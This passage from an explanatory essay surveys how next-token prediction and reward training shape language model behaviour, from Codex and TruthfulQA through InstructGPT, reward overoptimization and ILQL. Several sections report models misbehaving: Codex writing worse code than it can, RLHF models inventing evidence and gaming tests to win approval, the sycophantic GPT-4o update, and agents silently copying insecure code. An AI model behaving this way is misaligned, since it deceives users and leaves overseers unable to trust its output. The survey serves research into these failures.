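Chen and colleagues conclude that Codex was able to write better code than it did. The correct examples didn't contain the answer to the target problem, yet they got better code out of the same network. They call a model misaligned if it gives a worse output when it could have given the one the user wants, and if it can tell which of the two the user wants. They partly assumed that Codex met the last condition, supposing that a little extra training would teach it to recognize the instruction to write correct code.

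Another explanation is that buggy prompts were so unlike the training data that the model performed worse on them. Chen and colleagues doubt that this matters much, because GitHub has plenty of poor code and they chose common bugs. The effect of model size also counts against this explanation, since larger models should cope better with unusual prompts.

### Bugs in the code around newer models

Dinh, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models of Code Fail at Completing Code with Potential Bugs*, changed an operator to put a bug in the unfinished program itself. One such change cut the pass rate of CodeGen-2B-mono, a small open model, by more than half. *Coding in a Bubble?* (2026) reports a milder drop when models adapt existing code to a new setting. GPT-4o succeeded on the first attempt 68.67% of the time when it wrote the code from scratch, and 53.20% when it started from buggy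 code. Unlike the Codex test, both of these tests require the model to detect a bug and work around it, so some of the drop may come from a lack of skill.

*LLMs are Bug Replicators* (Guo, Ye and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models on real mistakes from Java projects. Each model received files cut off just before a line where a programmer had once made an error, and wrote the next line. On average, a model produced about 151 correct lines and 149 buggy ones. Of the buggy lines, 44% were identical to the programmer's original mistake (83% for GPT-4o). The projects are public, so the models may have memorized some of these lines. The study shows that models repeat human errors, but it doesn't test whether errors earlier in the file cause the models to make them.

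*Model See, Model Do?* (2026) reports that code models generated buggy versions at much higher rates than fixed ones, although their training data contained more fixes than bugs overall. How often each version appears in the data therefore doesn't fully explain which one a model repeats. The paper suggests that the bugs look natural to the model because they resemble slips that programmers often make elsewhere.

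*Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026) is the closest test of current systems. It studied coding agents, which are language models that can search a project's files, edit them and run programs. The researchers took 20 places in real C and C++ projects where a programmer had once left a security flaw, removed the code there, and asked the agent to fill it in from a short description. They varied only whether similar code elsewhere in the project included the necessary safety check. They then used an input known to trigger the original flaw to check whether the agent had recreated it.

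All five agents did worse when the similar code was insecure. The share of secure solutions fell by 35.4 percentage points on average, and from 91% to 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol. A general reminder to follow good security practice raised Sol's figures to 100% and 68%, which still left a gap of 32 points.

Sun and colleagues also tested, more directly than Chen and colleagues had, whether the models could recognize flaws in their own code. They asked three agents to review the flawed solutions each had just written, and the agents identified the flaw in 69.9% of cases on average. When asked instead to explain the code, the agents cited similar insecure code elsewhere in the project 76.5% of the time. The models rarely raised the problem unprompted. Claude Opus 5.5 warned the user in 11.8% of its flawed solutions, while Sol, GLM 5.3 and GPT-6 Astra never did.

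It is less clear that next-token prediction is the cause here. These agents have had much more training than Codex, and users often want them to follow a project's conventions. Codex also got worse after bugs in unrelated functions, whereas in a separate set of tasks, where agents wrote web applications, insecure neighbouring code made little consistent difference unless its flaws were of a kind that the new program could also have. These agents seem to have copied particular patterns. If they had inferred that the author was careless, they would presumably have become careless in general.

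### Popular falsehoods

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021) distinguishes two reasons why a model may state something false. The first is that the model has failed to learn something. GPT-3, for example, had not learned multiplication, and gave 14,812 as the product of 1,241 and 123 when the correct answer is 152,643. A better predictor would make fewer such errors. The second is that the falsehood is common in the training text, so a better predictor should repeat it more often. The paper calls falsehoods of this second kind imitative falsehoods.

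TruthfulQA contains 817 questions on subjects such as health, law and conspiracy theories, written to draw out falsehoods that models learn from human text. The best model tested, the largest GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthfulness, avoided falsehoods in 58% of its answers, compared with 94% for a person with internet access. The model's score was low partly because the researchers had discarded many questions that GPT-3 consistently got right.

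In most of the model families tested, larger models were less truthful. When asked what happens if you smash a mirror, the smallest GPT-3 said that you smash a mirror, while the largest said that you get seven years of bad luck. The scoring favors small models because an uninformative answer counts as truthful. But larger models also did worse on a multiple-choice version, which didn't offer uninformative answers.

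Lin and colleagues tested whether the larger models were failing because of how the questions were worded. They changed one to three words in each question to turn it into ordinary trivia of the same form, and larger models did better on these questions. Paraphrasing the original questions made little difference. The results are consistent with the models repeating popular errors, though the researchers could not rule out every other weakness related to the subject matter.

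The choice of prompt changed how often GPT-3's answers were false, but had no significant effect on how often they were both true and informative. Asking for the truth mainly led to more noncommittal answers. The best model gave true and informative answers 21% of the time, compared with 87% for the person tested.

These scores are for models from 2021, before developers routinely trained chatbots on human preferences. Lin and colleagues later added results for several newer models, including some trained that way. The newer models scored better, but still well below the person's score.

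### Answers that make improbable text

In the Codex and TruthfulQA experiments, a wrong answer fitted the text better than a right one. In *Embers of Autoregression* (autoregression is next-token prediction), McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) studied tasks with exactly one right answer and no popular misconception to repeat, such as decoding a cipher. They predicted from the training objective alone that models would still do better when the right answer was a probable piece of text.

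GPT-4 decoded a simple cipher correctly 51% of the time when the hidden message was a probable sentence and 13% of the time when it was an improbable string of words. In one example, the hidden message was "Well, it was not exactly planned from the beginning", and GPT-4 decoded it as "Wait, we are not prepared for the apocalypse yet." GPT-4 also reversed a list of words correctly 97% of the time when the result was a probable sentence and 53% when it wasn't.

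Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. The probability of an answer, given the cipher text, is proportional to its probability as ordinary text multiplied by how well it fits the cipher. Perfect decoding rules out every wrong answer, so the answers' probabilities as text make no difference. But suppose a model decodes imperfectly, and its reading of the letters favours the right answer over a wrong one by only 20 to 1. The right answer then gets 95% of the probability if the two are equally probable as text, but only 17% if the wrong one is 100 times more probable as text.

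The effect therefore depends on some lack of skill as well as a bias toward probable text. This makes it weaker evidence for Levine's argument than the Codex result, because a model that decodes badly may be unable to produce a better answer. People also misread unusual sentences as familiar ones, so the pattern is not unique to systems trained on prediction.

A model's accuracy also depends on how common the task is. Shifting each letter by 13 places is a popular way to hide text online, where it appears over 100 times more often than a shift of 12. GPT-4 could decode an example of the first but not the second, although neither is harder in principle. It also correctly applied the formula for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit, but failed when McCoy and colleagues changed the numbers in it.

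OpenAI trained o1 with RL to reason through a problem in writing before answering, which made it possible to see what RL does to these effects. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024), in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning, does it still show embers of autoregression?*, repeated some of the tests on o1-preview. The model did far better on rare tasks. It correctly formed acronyms from the second letters of words 99.9% of the time, compared with 100% for first letters. But its accuracy on the cipher still ranged from 47% for the least probable messages to 92% for the most probable. It also wrote more hidden reasoning when the answer was improbable.

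Some effects of task rarity returned on harder tasks. For example, o1 sorted lists into ordinary and reverse alphabetical order about equally well until McCoy and colleagues used lists in which every word began with "i". It then did substantially better at ordinary order. RL had reduced the traces of next-token prediction in this early reasoning model without removing them. One possible reason is that o1 still generates its reasoning as text, so probable words can lead it into errors there too.

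### A skill that prediction fails to teach

In a different kind of failure, training never finds the right answer, even though that answer would lower the loss. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (Bachmann and Nagarajan, 2024) demonstrated this with a path-finding puzzle. Several straight paths lead out from a central point, like the arms of a star. The model receives a shuffled list of the connections between points, the centre, and a goal at the end of one arm. It has to write out the points on the path from the centre to the goal.

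Only the first step is hard, because the model has to trace the right arm back from the goal to the centre. At each later step, it just has to find the current point in the list and copy the one connected to it.

During ordinary next-token training, called teacher forcing, the model sees the correct earlier tokens before it predicts each new one. When the task is to find a path through a graph, it can therefore learn to get every step after the first right by looking up connections, without learning to plan. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was reading cues from its questioner. When they gave a trained model the first step along an arm of the graph that didn't lead to the goal, it followed that arm anyway.

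Once the model has learned the shortcut, only its loss on the first step can still train it to plan, and Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that this isn't enough. With five arms, a model that guesses the first step is right 20% of the time, so its loss on that step is log 5 ≈ 1.61. Learning to plan would bring that loss close to zero. The next-token loss therefore favours the right answer here, unlike in the Codex experiment, where it favours more bugs after buggy code.

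As a check, they hid the earlier steps of the answer during training so the model could not use the shortcut. Models trained this way could solve the puzzle. *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* (2024) notes that the method did not work consistently, but takes the successes as further evidence that teacher forcing causes the problem.

A reward for reaching the goal would not necessarily help. If exactly one path y* earns a reward of 1, the policy gradient described earlier becomes π(y*)·∇log π(y*). This is the next-token gradient for the correct path, multiplied by the model's chance of producing that path. For a model guessing among five arms, the gradient therefore has the same direction as in next-token prediction but a fifth of the size. RL might still help a model that can write out a search before it answers, because the reward could then favour texts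 in which the search succeeds.

### A chess model that beats its teachers

In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained a model to predict the moves in recorded chess games, with no reward for winning. The model sometimes played better than every player in the data, which is the best evidence that a model trained by imitation can outperform the people it copies.

The improvement came from sampling at a low temperature. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable options. At temperature τ, the model raises each probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. At τ = 1 it samples from its original probabilities, and as τ approaches zero it always takes the most probable option.

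In the earlier example of scattered mistakes, an exact copy of the crowd is right 40% of the time. Lowering τ to 0.5 raises this to 90%, and to 0.25, over 99.9%. In chess, lowering τ works like a vote among the players, where the most popular move wins over scattered errors.

Voting can beat even the best player in the data because everyone blunders sometimes. If each player makes a sound move 90% of the time, only about 1.5% of players would get through 40 moves without a blunder. But a model that always picks the most common move would never blunder, as long as that move is sound in every position.

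When most players make the same mistake, the method makes it worse. At τ = 0.5, a 70–30 split in favour of a bad move becomes 84–16. The method would also fail in a position where the best move is a sacrifice that most weak players overlook. If all the games came from one player with fixed habits, there would be no other players' moves to offset that player's errors.

In TruthfulQA, Lin and colleagues had models answer at temperature zero, and the models still repeated popular misconceptions. Chen and colleagues used a temperature of 0.2 in the Codex bug experiment, and the gap between code written after buggy examples and code written after correct ones remained. A low temperature can remove unlikely mistakes, but after buggy examples a bug may be the most probable continuation.

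Chen and colleagues also measured how well a model's own probabilities pick out correct code, using a version of Codex that they had trained further on correct functions. This model solved 37.7% of the HumanEval problems with a single attempt. When they generated 100 programs for each problem and took the one with the highest average log-probability per token, the figure rose to 44.5%. When they instead used the tests to pick a program that worked, it rose to 77.5%. For the 33% of problems that make up the difference, the model had written at least one correct program but gave a higher average probability to a wrong one.

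## InstructGPT and rewards from human preferences

In January 2022, OpenAI made InstructGPT the default model on its API, the service customers use to send prompts to its models. InstructGPT is GPT-3 after further training on people's demonstrations and preferences. OpenAI explained in *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 had learned to predict the next word of internet text, rather than to safely do what the user wanted.

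Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, give examples of GPT-3 continuing a prompt instead of following it. When they asked the largest GPT-3, in French, for a short story about a frog that travels back in time to ancient Greece, it produced three more writing assignments. When they asked what a list in a piece of code was for, it produced four multiple-choice options and no answer. Both are reasonable predictions, since a one-line assignment on the web often belongs to a list of assignments, and a question about code may come from an exam. The researchers picked these prompts to illustrate the problem, and GPT-3 did answer the code question about half the time. They call the next-token objective "misaligned" because predicting a web page is a different aim from following a user's instructions helpfully and safely.

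### The three stages

OpenAI trained InstructGPT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which researchers had already used for summarizing text. The company hired about 40 contractors (labelers) to supply the feedback.

In the first stage, labelers wrote replies to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations for 16 passes with the usual next-token loss. After the first pass, the loss on demonstrations the model hadn't trained on began to rise, but further passes still improved people's ratings of its replies.

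In the second stage, labelers ranked between four and nine of the models' replies to each of about 33,000 prompts. A ranking of four replies gives six pairs, and a ranking of nine gives 36. The researchers used the pairs to train a reward model with six billion parameters, which takes a prompt x and a reply y and outputs a single number, r(x,y). They fitted it with the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula for paired comparisons, which turns the difference between two rewards into a probability:

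P(y₁ preferred to y₂) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x,y₁) − r(x,y₂)))

If two replies have rewards of 1.5 and 0.5, the formula gives a 73% chance that a labeler prefers the first. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the formula gives to the labeler's choice, so it is 0.31 if the labeler picks the first reply and 1.31 if the labeler picks the second. Training adjusts the rewards to minimize the average loss over all pairs.

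This loss depends only on the differences between rewards, so adding ten to every reward would leave all the probabilities unchanged. A high reward therefore means that labelers would probably prefer a reply to the alternatives, which may all be wrong. Labelers disagreed about a quarter of the time. The reward model correctly predicted 72.4% of the choices made by the labelers it had learned from and 69.6% of those made by other labelers.

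In the third stage, the language model wrote replies to about 31,000 customer prompts, and PPO trained it to raise the reward model's score. The objective included a weak KL penalty (β = 0.02) for moving away from the supervised model. By the formula for π* given earlier, scoring one point higher than another reply would multiply a reply's relative probability by e⁵⁰, or about 5 × 10²¹, at the optimum. People still rated the replies worse when the penalty was removed, and they also rated them worse when β was raised to 2.

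The final training of the largest model took 60 petaflop/s-days of computation, compared with 3,640 for the original GPT-3. OpenAI suggested that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had. The frog example fits this explanation, because a model that can write three plausible assignments in French can presumably write the story too.

### What each stage achieved

Labelers preferred replies from the smallest InstructGPT model, with 1.3 billion parameters, to those from the original GPT-3, with 175 billion. When both models had 175 billion parameters, labelers preferred InstructGPT's replies 85% of the time, or 71% when GPT-3's prompt included examples of good replies. On tasks where a reply should use only information from the prompt, such as summarization, InstructGPT's replies contained made-up information 21% of the time, compared with 41% for GPT-3.

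Supervised fine-tuning accounts for part of this improvement. Labelers rated the supervised models above GPT-3 even with its best prompt, and rated the models trained with RL higher still. In direct comparisons with the supervised model of the same size, the largest InstructGPT won 73.4% of the time. Ouyang and colleagues also report automatic scores after each stage. These are for the 175-billion-parameter models, and the last column is the version that the paper calls InstructGPT, which kept training on ordinary web text during RL:

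| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised | RL | RL with web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, true answers | 28.4% | 51.5% | 75.5% | 71.2% |
| TruthfulQA, true and informative answers | 25.1% | 27.1% | 75.2% | 68.9% |
| SQuADv2, reading comprehension | 64.3 | 57.7 | 43.7 | 59.9 |
| DROP, reasoning about a passage | 27.5 | 15.8 | 13.1 | 15.2 |
| French to English, BLEU | 38.9 | 36.9 | 24.2 | 34.3 |

Supervised fine-tuning nearly doubled the share of true answers on TruthfulQA but hardly changed the share that were both true and informative, so most of the extra true answers were uninformative. RL raised both shares, but the size of the gain depended on the prompt. When Ouyang and colleagues gave the models example answers and told them to reply "I have no comment" unless certain, InstructGPT's answers were true and informative only 31.5% of the time, compared with 24.2% for GPT-3. They describe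 the improvement in human evaluations as small but significant. In an early version of their paper, they wrote that InstructGPT gave true and informative answers about twice as often as GPT-3, but in the conference version they wrote only "more often".

The researchers call the declines on the other tests an "alignment tax". RL caused most of the decline on SQuADv2 and in translation, but most of the decline on DROP had already happened during supervised fine-tuning. Adding the next-token loss on web text to the RL objective reversed much of the decline that RL had caused. In tests on the smallest model, a stronger KL penalty, which keeps the model closer to the supervised one, could not do this even at 100 times its usual strength.

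The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RL. The RL models started from a model trained with fewer passes through the demonstrations than the supervised baseline, and their training also drew on tens of thousands of rankings that the baseline wasn't trained on. The rankings may have helped as much as the method that turned them into a reward.

### What the reward counts as success

InstructGPT is rewarded for writing a reply that labelers would prefer to the alternatives. Each episode consists of one prompt and one reply, so the reward can't depend on what happens to the user afterwards, such as whether the suggested code crashes when they run it.

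The labelers also did not write the prompts, so they had to guess what the user wanted. The researchers told them to skip prompts where the task was very unclear. This removed many of the cases in which the best reply would have been to ask the user a question, which makes Levine's complaint about ChatGPT's lack of clarifying questions less surprising. Labelers also generally skipped tasks that needed expertise they lacked, so the reward was based mostly on work they could assess.

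Some of InstructGPT's faults follow from what labelers approved. When the researchers asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, the model replied that there was no way to predict this accurately, and then listed several possibilities. They suspect the reward model had learned to favour hedging because they had told labelers to reward humility about what one knows. Another prompt asked how to steal from a grocery store without getting caught, and InstructGPT gave tips. During training, the labelers had put helpfulness to the user first. In the final evaluations they put truthfulness and harmlessness first, since those were what the researchers really cared about. OpenAI knew that the rewarded goal differed from the intended one and left the problem for later work.

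### Optimizing a reward model too far

The KL penalty was there to limit overoptimization, in which training keeps raising the reward model's score while the replies get worse. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how overoptimization develops. Human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used InstructGPT's reward model in place of human labelers. This "gold" model labeled 100,000 pairs of replies, most of which were used to train "proxy" reward models with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters. The researchers then optimized language models against a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's.

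They used two methods of optimization. One was RL with PPO. The other was best-of-n sampling, in which the language model writes n replies and the one with the highest proxy score is kept. Under both methods, the proxy score kept rising while the gold score rose, peaked and fell. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, the gold score R was approximately

best-of-n: R = d(α − β·d)

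RL: R = d(α − β·log d)

Here α and β are constants fitted to each experiment, and this β is unrelated to the KL coefficient. The first formula peaks at d = α/(2β) and the second at log d = α/β − 1. For best-of-n, the KL divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so one can calculate the number of samples beyond which the gold score falls. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.25, the gold score reaches its maximum of 1 when n is about 148. The best of 60,000 replies scores 0.66, about the same as the best of four. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000 and found it correctly predicted results up to 60,000.

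Random errors in the proxy alone would not make the gold score fall. Suppose the proxy score equals the gold score plus independent noise, with both normally distributed and equally variable. A reply that scores two points above average on the proxy will, on average, be one point above average on the gold score. Half of the apparent gain is noise, but a higher proxy score still predicts a better reply. For the gold score to fall, the errors must follow a different pattern. For example, the proxy may greatly overrate some unusual kind of reply that becomes common only once training selects for it.

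Larger proxies and more comparisons both led to higher gold scores, although proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Using a larger language model neither prevented overoptimization nor made it start much earlier. The KL penalty worked like stopping training early, although Gao and colleagues warn that this result could depend on their training settings.

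*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the RL formula also fits methods such as direct preference optimization, which train on comparisons without a separate reward model. It is still unclear how much human data it would take to delay the peak by a given amount. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that Gao and colleagues varied the number of comparisons but found no explicit law for the effect of that number.

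### When people approve of wrong answers

In the experiment by Gao and colleagues, even the gold score was a prediction of approval. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, measured approval and correctness separately. They trained models with seven billion parameters on two tasks with known answers. One task was to choose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argue for the choice, and the other was to write a program.

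For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One had learned from people's judgments of such arguments, and the other from the general preferences of users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' replies. They had too few human judgments of programs to train a reward model, so they rewarded each program that passed the two easiest tests for its problem. People had checked programs in a similar way in a pilot study.

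The researchers then hired 35 experienced readers, who had three minutes to judge each answer with the passage in front of them, and ten students, who had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it. They compared these judgments before and after RL:

| | Reading, task-specific reward | Reading, general reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval, percentage points | +6.0 | +9.4 | +14.3 |
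| Share of all judgments that were wrong | 42.9% → 58.5% | 40.8% → 48.2% | 31.3% → 45.7% |
| Share of wrong outputs judged correct | 41.0% → 65.1% | 46.7% → 70.2% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the readers were wrong more than half the time. The trained reading models invented more convincing evidence, including statistics, and argued more consistently for wrong answers. The trained programming model wrote code that was harder to read and passed the simple tests the students wrote. On one problem, its program passed every test the student had written but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for the earlier model's program. When Wen and colleagues used correctness as the reward, the models became more accurate and misled people far less often.

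In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll argue that flaws in the setup may explain much of this result. They found that the code cut each passage off after 482 tokens, although the average passage has about 5,000. When they used GPT-4o to check the shortened passages, some 86–88% lacked the information needed to answer the question. The reward models received the question, the two answers and the argument, but none of the passage. When the language model couldn't find the right answer, the reward model therefore couldn't identify it either, so training could only make the argument sound more plausible.

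Chandna and colleagues reran the reading task with the general reward. They supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model, and let it reason before answering. Accuracy then rose during RL from 49% to 72%. With the newer model but shortened passages, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not rerun the other two experiments or repeat the human study. The original paper's first author told them that human judges in an earlier study had not seen the whole story either. Chandna and colleagues reply that those judges had other aids.

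The human results still hold for the models that people judged, since readers who had the passage did accept more wrong answers after RL. But the rerun suggests that the cause was a reward computed without the facts, because the same kind of reward improved accuracy once the facts were available. The study is therefore good evidence about tasks that raters cannot check, and only weak evidence about how often ordinary preference training makes models misleading. The programming result has had less scrutiny, but the study's code also cut off about a third of the problem descriptions, and a limit on program length may have encouraged dense code.

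### GPT-4o and approval from users

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for feedback from users, rather than paid raters, has led to misleading behaviour in real products. The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 24 and 25 April 2025. The updated model was noticeably more sycophantic, meaning that it tried to please users at the expense of honesty. It flattered them, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

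By 2025, human preference was only one of several rewards OpenAI used. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes fine-tuning a base model on good replies written by people or existing models, then using RL with rewards from a variety of sources. These rewards cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the Model Spec (OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave), and whether users like it. The weight given to each reward helps determine how the model behaves.

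The April update added a reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had each looked beneficial separately but had together weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented figures, suppose the main reward gives an honest reply 1.0 and a flattering one 0.4, while the reward from user feedback gives them 0.5 and 0.9. The flattering reply gets the higher total once user feedback has more than 60% of the weight. If that weight starts at 40% and each of two changes adds 15 percentage points, either change alone leaves the honest reply ahead, but both together put the flattering one ahead. OpenAI has not published an experiment that separates the effects of its changes, some of which concerned memory and fresher data.

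None of the tests OpenAI required before release measured sycophancy. A trial with a small number of users went well, but it measured success partly by the same thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, so it was likely to favour a model that had learned to please. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway because users liked it. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on the night of Sunday 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

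This feedback came from the users themselves, whereas InstructGPT's labelers had to guess what users wanted. But people can like a reply that is bad for them or that they will later regret following. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, its first statement on the episode, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction instead. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. A reward for long-term satisfaction is harder to train on than a thumbs-up because it arrives much later and depends on many replies and on whatever else happens to the user in the meantime.

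## ILQL and learning a task from recorded conversations

Many organizations have records that connect what their staff said with how things later turned out for the customer. Offline RL can learn from such records. Snell, Levine and colleagues applied offline RL to language models one token at a time in implicit language Q-learning (ILQL). Developers choose what counts as success and compute the reward for each recorded conversation.

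### Combining what different people do well

Levine uses the example of a technical support team to explain how a model could do better than everyone in its data. One friendly technician cheers up irate customers by asking about their day, but then gives them the wrong answer. Another understands display drivers but has little charm. A model that imitated the most successful conversations would copy the friendly technician with irate customers and the expert with hard problems, but it would have nobody to copy when an irate customer had a hard problem.

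RL can also learn from conversations in which the friendly technician fails. These show that small talk improves a customer's mood, and the expert's conversations show that cheerful customers stay patient through a long repair. The model can then start with small talk and move on to the expert's repair, even if no recorded conversation contains both.

Suppose the friendly technician cheers up 90% of irate customers but solves only 20% of hard problems. The expert solves 80% of hard problems for cheerful customers and 10% for irate ones, who tend to give up. With an irate customer and a hard problem, neither technician succeeds more than 20% of the time. A model that cheered up customers as well as the friendly technician and then solved problems as well as the expert would succeed in 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 73% of cases.

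This figure assumes that customers who have just cheered up are as patient as those who were cheerful from the start. The model must also recognize a good mood from the text, or it can't match the end of one technician's small talk to the start of the other's successful repairs.

### Why averages can mislead

In the support example, it isn't enough to learn which messages usually preceded success, because the friendly technician's small talk usually preceded failure. Snell and colleagues illustrate the problem with film reviews that are rewarded for positive sentiment. Suppose every recorded ending after "The movie was" earns 0.6. Endings after "The movie wasn't" earn −1 nine times in ten, as in "wasn't good", and +1 the other time, as in "wasn't just good, it was a masterpiece".

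A single-step method estimates how well the recorded writers did after each word. It gives "was" a value of 0.6 and "wasn't" a value of 0.9 × (−1) + 0.1 × 1 = −0.8, so it chooses "was" and earns 0.6. A multi-step method also improves the later choices. The best recorded ending after "wasn't" earns +1, so the value of "wasn't" rises from −0.8 to 1 and the method chooses it instead.

The higher value is correct only because the model chooses the ending. If the +1 and −1 had come from different readers' reactions to the same review, the model could not choose between them, and −0.8 would be the right estimate.

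Fine-tuning on only the best-scoring reviews would also teach the model the +1 ending, because the data contain a complete example of it, but not the combination of small talk and expert repair, which no recorded conversation contains.

### The danger of untried replies

A multi-step method needs to know the best value available at each point to improve later choices. Taking the highest estimate over all possible tokens is risky because the data contain no evidence about most of them. Suppose 100 untried replies all have a true value of 0, and the network's estimates have independent, normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 0.2. The highest estimate will be about 0.5 on average. The method would choose that reply because of its error, and the next update would carry the error into the value estimates for earlier tokens.

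A model that learned by talking to people would try a reply it had overrated, get a poor result and lower its estimate. A model that learns only from a fixed set of records can't make this correction. In the Imbue interview, Levine called the general problem distributional shift. Offline RL is meant to change the policy, but a changed policy leads to situations that differ from the training data. Deep networks fit their training data very closely, a strength that becomes a weakness when the situations change. When his group started working on offline RL in 2019, he said, "it was basically like nothing worked".

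The remedy he described is pessimism about unfamiliar actions. Conservative Q-Learning, a method by his student Aviral Kumar and others, lowers the estimated value of actions during training, with larger reductions for less familiar ones. If the reductions are the right size, they cancel the overestimates. The model still has to generalize to actions that are close enough to the recorded ones, because a model that avoided everything new would only imitate.

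### How ILQL works

At each token, ILQL trains a network to estimate the value V(h) of the history h and the Q-value Q(h,a) of adding token a to it. The history contains everything the two speakers have written so far. When the model ends its turn, the next history, h′, also includes the other speaker's reply.

For each recorded token, training reduces the squared error

(R(h,a) + γV(h′) − Q(h,a))²

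where R is the immediate reward, usually zero until the end of a turn, and γ is a discount that makes later rewards count for less. Snell and colleagues set γ to 0.99. Each update moves information about a reward one token earlier in the conversation. Because the error is squared, Q(h,a) settles on the average over the replies that followed, so one lucky reply doesn't make a message look reliably good.

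V(h) should be close to the value of the best token that people wrote at that point. ILQL approximates this maximum using expectile regression, which penalizes underestimates more than overestimates. If u = Q(h,a) − V(h), the loss for V is

τ·u² when u is positive, and (1 − τ)·u² when u is negative

At τ = 0.5, the loss weights underestimates and overestimates equally, so V(h) becomes the average of the Q-values in the data. ILQL is then the same as the single-step method that the researchers used for comparison. At τ = 0.9, the loss weights an underestimate nine times as heavily as an overestimate of the same size, which pushes V(h) toward the highest Q-value. The calculation uses only recorded tokens, so it never takes the maximum over tokens that aren't in the data.

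In the film example, the value of "The movie wasn't" is the V that satisfies

τ × 0.1 × (1 − V) = (1 − τ) × 0.9 × (V + 1)

This gives −0.8 at τ = 0.5, 0 at τ = 0.9 and 0.83 at τ = 0.99. ILQL would rate "wasn't" above "was" only if τ were above about 0.97. Snell and colleagues used values from 0.6 to 0.9, so their versions of ILQL would miss a good ending this rare. But raising τ also gives more weight to any Q-value that is too high by mistake.

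A further term in the loss provides the pessimism:

−α·log(exp Q(h,a) / Σ exp Q(h,a′))

where the sum covers every token a′ in the vocabulary. This is the next-token loss with Q-values in place of the network's usual outputs. It raises the Q-value of the recorded token relative to all the others, and α controls how strongly.

To write a reply, ILQL combines these estimates with πβ, an ordinary language model fine-tuned on the same records:

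π(a|h) ∝ πβ(a|h)·exp(β(Q(h,a) − V(h)))

The formula resembles the one for π* given earlier, with the advantage in place of the reward. Here β multiplies instead of dividing, so a larger β moves the model further from the recorded behaviour. In the film example, if the Q-values are accurate and each ending is one token, the model completes "The movie wasn't" with the good ending 45% of the time at β = 1 and 99.7% at β = 4. (V(h) is the same for every token at a given point, so it cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled.)

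Developers can therefore change β without more training. A common alternative is to train a separate policy on the recorded tokens, weighting each token by its advantage. When Snell and colleagues tried this with three settings, one came close to ILQL's score and the other two did far worse.

### One set of dialogues and three rewards

The clearest test of whether the reward changed the model's behaviour was a guessing game about pictures. The model saw a picture's caption and asked another program questions about the picture. A third program tried to identify the picture from the dialogue. The game ended when this program ranked the right picture high enough, and the model lost a point for each turn before that.

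Snell and colleagues trained ILQL models on the same human dialogues with three different rewards. The standard reward only subtracted one point per turn. Another also subtracted two points for an answer of exactly "yes" or "no". The strictest subtracted two points for any answer containing an expression from a list, such as "maybe", "can't" or "looks". The model could not choose the answers, so it had to learn which questions would lead to better ones.

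| Method | Standard reward | Yes/no penalty | Stricter penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| ILQL | −5.21 | −5.57 | −6.57 |
| Single-step RL | −5.14 | −5.91 | −7.63 |
| Filtered fine-tuning | −5.07 | −7.48 | −9.13 |
| Plain fine-tuning | −5.25 | −10.85 | −15.16 |

With the standard reward, the methods hardly differ, which the researchers attribute to the human questions already being close to optimal for that goal. With the yes/no penalty, the fine-tuned model loses 5.6 more points, or about 2.8 yes-or-no answers per game. The ILQL model trained with this penalty receives only about one such answer in every dozen games and still identifies the picture almost as quickly, scoring −5.41 under the standard reward.

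ILQL's advantage over single-step RL is less certain for the yes/no penalty, where the gap is 0.34 and each score has a margin of error of 0.13 or 0.14. The researchers also reported the best of twelve settings for ILQL but the best of only four for single-step RL, which may favor ILQL. The gap of 1.06 for the stricter penalty is more convincing.

The model trained with the yes/no penalty learned to ask questions such as "is it day or night?" and "what color is kite?" But the rewards checked only for certain strings, so a model could avoid the penalty without asking useful questions. In one sample game, the model trained with the stricter penalty asked about the colour of people's shirts, then their trousers, then both again. All four answers were "black". The repeated questions added no information but avoided the two-point penalty. Taken literally, the string rule would also penalize the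 answer "snow", because it contains "no".

### Wordle and a test of repeated improvement

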